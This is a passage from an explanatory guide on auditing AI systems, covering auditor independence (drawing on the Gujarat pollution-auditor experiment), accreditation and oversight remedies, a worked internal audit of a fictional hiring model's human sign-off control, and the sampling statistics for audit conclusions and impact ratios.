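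One of three objections Schuett concedes is that internal audit slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before releasing GPT-4, and an audit that found flaws in those methods could have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that rushed releases are also expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The reply is convincing for failures that embarrass the company, but less so for harms to other people that never affect its share price.

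Senior managers can also gain control of the internal audit function by finding informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Schuett therefore wants external auditors as well. The benefits of internal audit also depend on people who are able and willing to find faults, and hardly any methods exist for auditing the most advanced AI.

Schuett's case for internal audit rests mostly on experience in other industries. The cited studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The argument is strongest for the board, which needs its own source of information whether or not outsiders trust that source. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too weak a basis for outsiders' confidence.

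### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

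Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The gap suggests that some auditors skipped measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

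- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

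The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for suspended particles in the air, while back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but back-checks found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors reported nearly 85 per cent of readings as compliant, compared with 56 per cent in the back-checks.

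The new rules cut that 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size amounts to 89 per cent of the legal limit. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

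About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping them shrinks the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers give reasons to believe these high readings were genuine.

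The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had made the reductions, and most of them were still over the limit afterwards or had been far above it to begin with. Better audits probably changed these plants' behaviour because they had the most reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

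The researchers tested the rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They expect the rules to depend on one another, because auditors could pocket better pay if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if back-checks were used without random assignment. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

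They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but caution that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### What AI audits have and lack

Most AI audits resemble the system Gujarat had before the experiment, in that companies generally choose their own auditors. Raji and colleagues note that even the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act called auditors "independent" even though the audited company chose and paid them.

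Safeguards on payment are slightly stronger. Philanthropy covers part of the cost of assessing leading developers, and companies pay the rest. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI, forbids payment that depends on the result, such as paying only for a favourable report, and requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Under these standards, a company could still hire a more lenient auditor next time.

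AI audits rarely have anything like a back-check. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and seven linked to some documentation and only four to results. Outsiders can't repeat an audit without seeing how it was done. Journalists and academics sometimes test the same product independently, but they cannot check findings that rest on confidential records.

An accuracy bonus would be even harder to introduce. Gujarat had fixed pollution limits and standard ways of measuring pollution, whereas only 7 per cent of the AI auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. If two of them disagreed, it would often be unclear whether one had made a mistake or they had measured different things. Back-checks would work better for tests of systems than for reviews of governance. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates,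 but would have no similar way to check a judgement about whether a board supervises its executives well enough.

AI audits also have weaker consequences than Gujarat's. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator disconnected utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants in the study. Among the AI auditors, 65 per cent said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that nobody made. Copying Gujarat's rules on choosing and paying auditors would probably make AI audits more truthful, but without penalties it might not make the systems any safer.

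### Accreditation

An accreditation scheme would let a professional body certify auditors who meet its requirements and expel those who do poor work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code. Training seems to help: in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the supply of services and had no meaningful effect on quality in several studies of accountants.

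AI auditors are unenthusiastic about accreditation. In the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey, 75 of the 152 respondents ranked it last among their regulatory priorities. Accreditation could become a formality. It could also exclude journalists, community groups and independent researchers, who have exposed many of the best-known failures.

The auditors in Gujarat were certified when they filed the false reports, which is another reason for doubt. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but a competent auditor may still want to please the client. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every system they examined where the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor, so accreditation is better seen as a minimum for such systems than as a cure for the conflict of interest.

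### Cooling-off periods and other limits on auditors

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and the firm that audits it. Related rules stop auditors from owning shares in a client, selling it other services or auditing it for too long.

Selling other services to the companies they audit may compromise auditors' independence. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and many people believe that fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the accounting scandal. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of private garages that tested car emissions, which found that garages with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But another study found that such opportunities did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

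Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditing organisations were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But an auditor who frequently changes clients has to keep learning how each one works, which could take a long time at a large technology platform. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because the next auditor also wanted to please the plant.

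The main objection to a strict ban on auditors owning shares in the AI companies they audit is that it could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of the most advanced systems. Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing.

The researchers suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company, while other team members should disclose any they hold. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The researchers acknowledge that a lead auditor might then become a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest who does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might reduce this risk.

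A limit on income from any one client would also be difficult to apply. In other fields the limit is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so a specialist auditor could easily exceed that limit unless it also worked for other kinds of clients.

### An overseer of auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation.

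This remedy most resembles Gujarat's back-checks, because someone else examines the auditor's work. Raji and colleagues cite two encouraging studies from finance. In one, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect produced better audits than those it could not. In the other, inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

Still, respondents in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked a central body to oversee AI systems among their lowest options, and 73 per cent wanted agencies that know particular industries to share responsibility for regulating audits. A body that understands hiring software may know little about medical devices. An AI overseer would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the firms it inspects, which could recreate the conflicts of interest it was meant to control.

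Strict oversight is also expensive. By one estimate, listed US companies spend an average of $2.2 million to meet the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Similar costs could keep small AI companies out of the market.

The PCAOB does not publish the defects it finds if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. That gives firms a reason to improve, but in the meantime people who rely on their audits may not know about the defects.

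### Payment that the audited company does not control

The most direct remedy is to stop the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry body that collects a levy. Insurers have an interest in accuracy because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have little reason to look for harms that their policies do not cover.

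A central fund would be closest to the Gujarat design. Someone would have to set the fee and match auditors to companies. A low fee would encourage auditors to cut corners. Random assignment works when any qualified auditor can do the job, but an AI audit may need an expert in biological weapons or medical imaging. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

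Companies may also refuse to show trade secrets to an auditor they did not choose. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks. This would protect secrets but let the company watch what the auditor looks at, unless someone else ran the equipment.

Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a particular payment model because evidence on alternatives is so limited. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and for progress by the end of the year. The Gujarat results make changing how auditors are paid the most promising of these remedies, but only as part of a package that includes checks on the auditor's work.

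A board can adopt some of these measures without a new law. It can choose the outside firm itself, fix the fee before work begins and pay another firm to repeat a random sample of the tests. Large customers could do the same by sharing the cost of auditing a common supplier.

### Questions to ask about an auditor

Someone who has to decide how far to trust an auditor can ask:

- **Who chose the auditor, and who can dismiss them?** For internal audit, the answer should be the board. If the chief executive decides the head of audit's pay or budget, the reporting line offers less protection than it seems to.
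- **How much does the auditor stand to lose by reporting bad news?** Ask what share of its income comes from this client, what else it sells to the client and whether it needs access to the client's next model.
- **Did anyone on the team help to build the system, design its controls or write its tests?** Ask about recent jobs and shareholdings too, including those of subcontractors.
- **Who set the scope, and could the auditor extend it?** An auditor who may answer only the company's questions can be honest and still miss the main problem.
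- **Who could change or block the report?** The company should be able to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but not to remove a conclusion it dislikes.
- **Has anyone repeated part of the auditor's work?** If not, ask whether the auditor kept enough records for someone else to do so.
- **How often does the auditor report serious failures?** A long run of favourable reports may mean that its clients are good. In Gujarat, it meant that auditors were reporting what their clients wanted.

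## Carrying out an internal audit, from plan to follow-up

An internal audit of an AI system starts with a plan and ends when the auditors have checked that the organisation fixed the problems they found. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out SMACTR, a framework that covers most of this work in five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. It is meant for a team of employees to check a product against the company's own ethical principles before launch. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, illustrated the framework with two invented clients, so the paper explains how to run such an audit but offers no evidence that one works.

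Professional internal auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The standards fill gaps in SMACTR, which has little on how to test whether staff follow a rule over time or how to ensure that promised fixes happen. They apply to any subject and contain few instructions specific to AI. The institute has begun to issue mandatory requirements for particular topics, but those listed in KPMG's *IIA Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026) cover cybersecurity, third parties, organisational behaviour and, soon, resilience. For AI, the institute offers guidance in its AI Auditing Framework, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes new tools to help auditors apply it.

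A fictional example shows how the two procedures fit together. A retailer's data team built a model that scores job applications and recommends rejecting those with low scores. Under company policy, a trained recruiter must read the application, record a reason and sign off before any rejection goes out. The company rejects 6,000 applicants a year this way. After the first year, the board's audit committee asks internal audit whether the human check works.

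### Scoping

In the scoping stage, the auditors find out what the system is for and whom it could harm, but hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them the original requirements document and a statement of the principles the system should meet. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes the likely harms and their severity. They also look for similar systems, such as the hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

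Company principles are often too vague to test. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to judge whether the existing criteria are adequate and, if not, to find better ones in discussion with the board or senior managers. Before anyone has seen a result, the retailer's auditors and audit committee agree on two criteria and a limit on failures. A recruiter must sign off before the rejection email goes out, and the recorded reason must be consistent with the application. At most 5 per cent of rejections may fail on either point.

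The auditors write down the scope, which here covers the sign-off for every rejection in the past 12 months. The scope excludes whether the model's scores are accurate or fair, because checking that requires statistical tests of the model.

The auditors then draw up a work programme that lists the tasks, the methods and who will do what. If they plan to use a sample, the programme should state which cases they will draw from, how many they will take and whether they will apply the result to the cases they don't sample. The head of internal audit must approve the programme before work starts, and any later changes to it. If managers restrict access to people or data, the auditors first try to resolve the problem with those managers. If that fails, the head of internal audit must take it to the board.

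### Mapping and the walkthrough

In the mapping stage, auditors learn how the system works and who is responsible for each part. They produce a list of the people involved, a map of the development process, an overview of the system and a review of its earlier versions. They also interview staff, and Raji and colleagues advise them to listen for what the system's metrics leave out. For example, whoever set the retailer's cut-off score made a value judgement about how many good applicants the company would lose to save recruiters' time, and the company may never have written that judgement down.

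The walkthrough, a technique from financial auditing, is useful at this stage. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, describes how an auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the staff what they think the procedure requires.

The retailer's auditors follow one application from upload to rejection email. When they sit with a recruiter, they see that the screen shows the model's score before the application. They also see a button that signs off a page of 25 rejections at once and enters the same reason for each. The policy does not mention the button, and nobody brought it up in the interviews because the recruiters think of it as a convenience.

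The auditors can already use this discovery to question the control's design effectiveness, meaning whether it would work if competent people with the necessary authority followed it. They should also ask whether recruiters may overrule the score and whether they have time to review the rejections. With 6,000 rejections over 250 working days, recruiters have 24 to review each day, which takes four hours at ten minutes each. If the company has set aside one hour a day, the control cannot work as written.

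An audit before launch can test the design of such a control but not whether people follow it. The company would therefore need a second audit after the system had been running for a while, even if the first went well.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard tool in safety engineering. A team lists how each step of a process could fail, why it might fail and what would follow. In SMACTR, auditors begin the analysis during mapping, use it to decide what to test, and update it with the test results. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

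Engineers commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection. A high detection score is bad, because it means the organisation would probably not notice the failure. They multiply the three scores to get a priority number. One line of the retailer's analysis might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Likely cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
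|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter signs off a rejection | Recruiter has not read the application | Suitable applicant loses the chance of a job | Batch button, heavy workload | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |

The detection score is 9 because an unread application leaves the same sign-off in the log as one a recruiter read carefully. A breakdown of the whole screening system might score 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 1 for detection, since everyone would notice it at once. Its priority number would be only 12, so the auditors would spend their time on the sign-off.

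These numbers are judgements and useful only for ranking, so the unread application is not 26 times as bad as the breakdown. As in a risk register, multiplying can also hide a rare catastrophe, so auditors should look separately at anything with a very high severity score.

The analysis should describe how people actually use the system. A recruiter with 24 rejections to clear before lunch may treat the score as the decision, even if the retailer's data team assumes that recruiters weigh it alongside other evidence.

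### Collecting the records

During artefact collection, auditors use a checklist of the documents that the development team should have produced. Two of these, the model card and the datasheet, are specific to AI. A model card describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and who is in it. One of the invented clients in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors learn from the datasheet that 77.8 per cent of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a good reason to test the product on older customers.

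The retailer's auditors also need records of the human check. They ask for the recruiters' training records, the logs of sign-offs and rejection emails, applicants' complaints, and the change history of the recruiters' screen, which should show when the batch button was added and who approved it.

Some documents will probably be missing. Under SMACTR, auditors can have the product team write them afterwards or write them on their own. These documents help people understand the system, but they are poor evidence of what the team considered at the time. Auditors should mark them with the date of writing. They should also be careful not to write too much themselves, since they may later have to audit their own work. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence must decide whether to report the gap as a finding.

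### Testing whether people follow the control

Auditors next test operating effectiveness, meaning whether people followed the control over a period. PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest:

- **Inquiry.** The auditors ask recruiters whether they read every application. Recruiters may simply repeat the policy, so this is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works.
- **Observation.** The auditors watch a recruiter work for a morning. People tend to take more care when someone is watching.
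- **Inspection.** The auditors check the logs and recorded reasons for past rejections. A log can establish that someone signed off and when, but not that they read anything.
- **Re-performance.** The auditors repeat the check themselves, or ask a trained recruiter from another team to read the application without seeing the score or the original decision.

In SMACTR's testing stage, auditors focus on the system itself, trying inputs designed to provoke the failures in their FMEA, such as unusual combinations of characteristics. The retailer's auditors could test the human check in a similar way. With the head of internal audit's approval, they could add some strong fictional applications with artificially low scores, without telling the recruiters, and count how many the recruiters advance despite the scores.

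The retailer's auditors should draw past cases from the log of rejection emails. If they used the log of sign-offs, every case would have a sign-off and the control could not fail the test. They should also select the cases at random themselves, because a manager asked for typical files has good reason to pick tidy ones.

### What a clean sample proves

The auditors draw 60 rejections at random and find that a recruiter signed off every one before the email went out. They cannot conclude that this happened for all 6,000, but they can calculate the exception rate above which a sample with no exceptions would be very unlikely.

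Suppose a share *p* of all rejections lack a proper sign-off. The chance that one random case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the exception rate. An auditor who always uses this method will set the limit too low in at most one audit in 20. With 25 clean cases the limit is about 11 per cent, and at least 59 are needed to bring it below 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation.

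A single exception raises the limit considerably. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the US accounting profession's guide to sampling, gives these limits for a large population:

| Random cases checked | Limit with no exceptions | Rejections out of 6,000 | Limit with one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 680 | 17.7% |
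| 60 | 4.9% | about 290 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 180 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 60 | 1.6% |

Some auditors accept less certainty, such as the 90 per cent confidence level used in guidance from the US housing department, HUD (2011). The guidance sets a sample of 48 cases if the auditor can tolerate an exception rate of 5 per cent, and 23 cases if the auditor can tolerate 10 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on the harm an exception causes. A company might tolerate missing signatures on 10 per cent of its expense claims, but a 10 per cent exception rate in the retailer's rejections would affect 600 people a year.

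Because the retailer keeps electronic logs, its auditors can also compare the times of all 6,000 sign-offs and emails. They find 42 rejections (0.7 per cent) with no sign-off, all from one weekend when a software update sent emails automatically. At that rate, a random sample of 60 would miss every exception about two times in three, so the clean sample is unsurprising. The exception rate is well below the 5 per cent that the committee would tolerate, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. The auditors should still report the 42 cases, because another update could cause the same problem on a busier weekend.

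Checking whether recruiters read the applications takes more work, because someone has to read each file. The auditors find nine of their 60 cases in which the application contradicts the recorded reason. One recruiter wrote "no retail experience" about an applicant who had worked in a shop for three years. Nine out of 60 is 15 per cent, and McGraw Hill's table gives an upper limit of 24.8 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, fewer than one random sample in 200 would contain nine or more exceptions, so the control has failed the second criterion.

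The auditors can now conclude that recruiters gave a wrong reason for roughly 900 rejections a year, and possibly almost 1,500. This does not show that the company should have hired or even interviewed these applicants. The auditors also cannot conclude that recruiters read the applications in the other 85 per cent of cases, since a recruiter can enter a plausible reason without reading the application.

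### Writing up the findings

In the reflection stage, auditors compare the test results with the expectations they recorded during scoping. The retailer's auditors return to their FMEA and raise the occurrence score for unread applications from 5 to 7, which takes the priority number from 315 to 441. Auditors and engineers then agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The audit team also compiles the records of how the company developed and checked the system into a design history file, and condenses it into a summary report. An audit can also lead a company to delay or cancel a system. Raji and colleagues suggest this as an option for another of their invented clients, which wants a tool to screen for child abuse, because errors could separate families or leave a child in danger.

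Each finding needs enough detail for a manager to act on it. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests recording the criteria, the condition (what the auditors found), the root cause, the effect and the significance. The retailer's main finding could read as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A recruiter must read each application before rejecting it. At most 5% of recorded reasons may be inconsistent with the application. |
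| Condition | The application contradicted the recorded reason in 9 of 60 random cases. |
| Root cause | The batch button enters one reason for 25 applicants, and recruiters have too little time. |
| Effect | Suitable applicants may lose a chance of a job without anyone having considered them. |
| Grade | High |
| Management's response | Remove the button by 31 March and limit each recruiter's daily caseload by 30 April. |
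| Owner | Head of recruitment |

To find the root cause, the auditors have to keep asking why. If they stopped at "recruiters did not read the applications", the company would probably send a reminder to all staff. By asking why recruiters did not read them, the auditors trace the problem to the button and the workload, which the company can change.

Auditors grade findings so that managers know what to fix first. They should use the same scale in every audit, based on likelihood and impact, or grades will depend on which managers object most. Under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls, the severity of a weakness depends on what it could reasonably allow to happen, not on whether the harm has already occurred. By the same reasoning, a finding should not get a lower grade even if the head of recruitment argues that the nine applicants were weak and would have been rejected anyway.

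Managers, not auditors, decide how to fix the problems an audit finds. If managers dispute a finding, the auditors must discuss it with them but do not have to change it without a valid reason. The final report can include a statement from each side.

The working papers are the auditors' record of the work behind the report. They should be complete enough for another competent auditor to repeat the work and reach the same result. At the retailer, this means keeping the 60 application numbers, the method of random selection, the date on which the auditors copied the logs, and an explanation of each exception. The papers should also name who did each test and who reviewed it.

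### Limited and reasonable assurance

The audit report's conclusion should make clear how much confidence the evidence supports. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for the auditor to state positively whether a control works. Limited assurance rests on less work or less access. In accounting, auditors usually word a limited assurance conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem.

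The retailer's auditors might conclude with reasonable assurance that the human check was not effective from January to December. They would add that recruiters signed off almost all rejections in time but often recorded reasons that the applications contradicted, and that the audit did not cover the accuracy or fairness of the scores. If the auditors had only read the policy and interviewed the head of recruitment, they could have given limited assurance at most, and might have reported that they had seen nothing to suggest the check was badly designed. A hurried board member could easily have mistaken that true statement for evidence that the check worked.

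The access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion the audit is meant to support. According to Gomez and colleagues, organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and written procedures show how it designed its controls. To judge whether the controls work in practice, auditors also need interviews, incident records and similar evidence. Without the access they need, they should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

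A limited review can still be useful if its limits are clear. For example, METR reviewed the method OpenAI had used to check whether outsiders could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to give it dangerous capabilities, and recommended improvements. METR worked from documents, without access to the model's parameters, so its review supports a conclusion about the method but not about what the model could do.

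Reasonable assurance is the auditor's judgement about all the evidence together, including whether the logs were complete and whether staff told the truth. It is not the same as 95 per cent confidence, which applies to one sample and one question. Many organisations also use a simple scale, such as "satisfactory", "partially satisfactory", "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory". These labels are convenient, but readers still need the scope and findings to know what was judged satisfactory.

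### Who receives the report

The head of internal audit approves the final report and sends it to people who can make sure the organisation acts on it. At the retailer, these are the audit committee, the chief executive, the head of recruitment and the leader of the data team. The committee may get a short version and the data team a technical one, but both should contain the same conclusion and grades. The report must explain any limits on the scope, name the people responsible for each fix and give their deadlines.

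Rejected applicants will not normally see the audit report. Raji and colleagues hope that outside auditors can use the documents from internal audits, but the company would have to release them first.

### Following up until the finding is closed

SMACTR's final stage produces a plan for fixing the problems the audit found. The Institute of Internal Auditors also requires auditors to confirm that managers have carried out such plans. The auditors keep a list of open findings, ask about progress and check more thoroughly where the risk is greater. If managers miss a deadline, the auditors must get an explanation. The head of internal audit must then decide whether managers, by doing nothing, have accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to take. If they have, and senior managers do not resolve it, the matter goes to the board.

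Completing an action may not solve the problem. The retailer removes the batch button in March and limits caseloads in April, and the head of recruitment asks the auditors to close the finding. The auditors can confirm immediately that the button is gone. But recruiters might now paste the same reason into each file by hand, so the auditors wait until the end of June. By then recruiters have handled about 1,000 rejections under the new rules, and the auditors draw 60 of them at random.

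If all 60 recorded reasons are consistent with the applications, the upper limit is 4.9 per cent and the auditors can close the finding. With one exception the limit would be 7.7 per cent, which is too high. A sample of 100 with one exception would pass, with a limit of 4.7 per cent. The auditors have to choose the sample size before they start, because the 95 per cent confidence would no longer hold if they kept adding cases until the result passed.

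### How often to repeat the audit

Organisations usually audit high-risk areas yearly, which gives staff a predictable schedule. But an audit's conclusions may no longer apply after a reorganisation changes the recruiters or a software update changes the screen they use.

Quarterly audits give more recent evidence, but they are uncommon even in high-risk industries. A formal audit often takes several weeks, and the people being audited have to spend time on interviews and document requests. Splitting a sample across quarters also weakens the conclusion about each quarter. If the retailer's auditors spread their 60 cases evenly over four quarters, they could still draw a conclusion about the whole year, but 15 clean cases in one quarter would only put the limit for that quarter at 18 per cent. Gomez and colleagues think audits every three or six months make sense after a serious incident or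 for the fastest-changing risks.

An ad hoc review responds to an event, such as a complaint, a change of model or the discovery that someone skipped a required approval. Auditors with an established method for rapid reviews can finish one in six to eight weeks, usually providing limited assurance. Too many ad hoc reviews would take auditors away from their planned work and burden staff who may already be dealing with an emergency.

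In continuous auditing, software tests controls all the time. At the retailer, a program could compare the sign-off and email logs every night and alert the auditors to any rejection without a sign-off. It would have caught the faulty update after one day, but it would not have detected that recruiters were entering false reasons. Somebody would also have to check that the program still worked. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the most technically demanding and least mature option.

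The retailer would do best to combine these. It could run the nightly comparison, audit the whole process once a year and add a review whenever the data team replaces the model or changes the recruiters' screen. Auditors should also vary what they test and when, because recruiters who know that the auditors always look at November may be careful only in that month.

### Common failures and their signs

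Missing records can prevent an audit from reaching any conclusion, whether the organisation never kept them or deleted them on schedule. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a developer's system erased conversations before investigators could use them to study an incident. Warning signs include documents all dated the week before the audit, logs that start after the audit period begins, and reports that cite interviews for facts that should be in a log.

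Managers may cut the scope after the auditors start to find problems. They may say that the team is too busy, or that a new version will soon make the current one irrelevant. Scope can change for good reasons, and auditors need the freedom to extend it. A reader should compare the scope in the approved work programme with the scope in the final report, and ask who requested any cut and whether the board knew. At the retailer, a report that covered only whether sign-offs existed would have left out the main finding.

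Softened findings are harder to detect. A draft might say "recruiters did not read applications", while the final report says "there is an opportunity to strengthen documentation" and lowers the grade from high to medium. Such a change doesn't prove pressure, since discussion with managers can correct mistakes, but the working papers should contain new evidence to justify it. Supervisors usually remove their review notes once the auditors have dealt with them, which can make it impossible to trace how a finding changed. The Institute of Internal Auditors also allows a separate record of the notes and how the auditors resolved them. Boards should require this record for every finding graded high.

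Organisations can also close findings without fixing the problem. The head of recruitment might issue a new policy, hold a training session and mark the finding as complete, while recruiters carry on as before. The clearest signs are closures supported only by a manager's statement, several closures just before a board meeting, and the same finding reappearing under another name in the next audit. A board can ask how many closed findings the auditors retested and how many of those failed.

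Finally, a company may place the report under legal privilege, which in countries such as the United States and Britain generally protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. The company's lawyers commission the audit so that, for example, rejected applicants who sue cannot obtain the report. This can be reasonable, because managers may speak more frankly and the company may need advice about whether it has broken the law. But lawyers may then restrict who sees the report to preserve the privilege. The people who run the system may never learn what is wrong with it, and the findings may not appear on the auditors' follow-up list. Signs of this include a report addressed only to the general counsel and a board that received only a spoken summary. A company can reduce the problem by asking its lawyers for separate advice on liability while the internal auditors report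 their findings to the board and follow them up as usual.

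## What tests of an AI system can and cannot show

The retailer's auditors tested the human check but not the model. Running a system shows how it handled the test inputs. Any conclusion about other inputs is an inference, and its reliability depends on how many cases the auditor tried, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### The margin of error in an impact ratio

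Suppose the auditors take a random sample of past applications and find that the model passes 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. But another sample would have given a somewhat different ratio, so the auditors need a confidence interval around it.

Statisticians usually calculate this interval on the logarithm of the ratio. If each group has *n* applicants, the standard error of the logarithm is:

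√(0.7/(0.3*n*) + 0.6/(0.4*n*))

With 100 applicants per group, this comes to 0.196. For a 95 per cent interval, the auditors multiply it by 1.96, which gives 0.384. They then divide and multiply 0.75 by e^0.384, or about 1.47, so the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.10. Larger samples narrow it:

| Applicants per group | Impact ratio | 95% interval | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
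| 100 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 | Neither that the model favours men nor that it doesn't |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 | It favours men, but the true ratio may be above 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 | The true ratio is below 0.8 |

With 100 applicants per group, the 0.8 threshold is close to useless on its own. Even if the model passed 40 per cent of both groups in the long run, chance alone would put the ratio below 0.8 in about one sample in five. A small sample can also hide a real disparity. An employer whose tool passed 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women could report a reassuring ratio of 0.85, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.59 to 1.22. A reader who sees only the ratio would not know that the long-run ratio could plausibly be well below 0.8.

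At these selection rates, the auditors need about 3,500 applicants per group before the whole interval falls below 0.8. The retailer rejects 6,000 applicants a year, which implies roughly 9,200 applicants in total, so one year of records would be enough if about half the applicants are women. For smaller groups, such as women of one ethnicity, the auditors might need several years of records.

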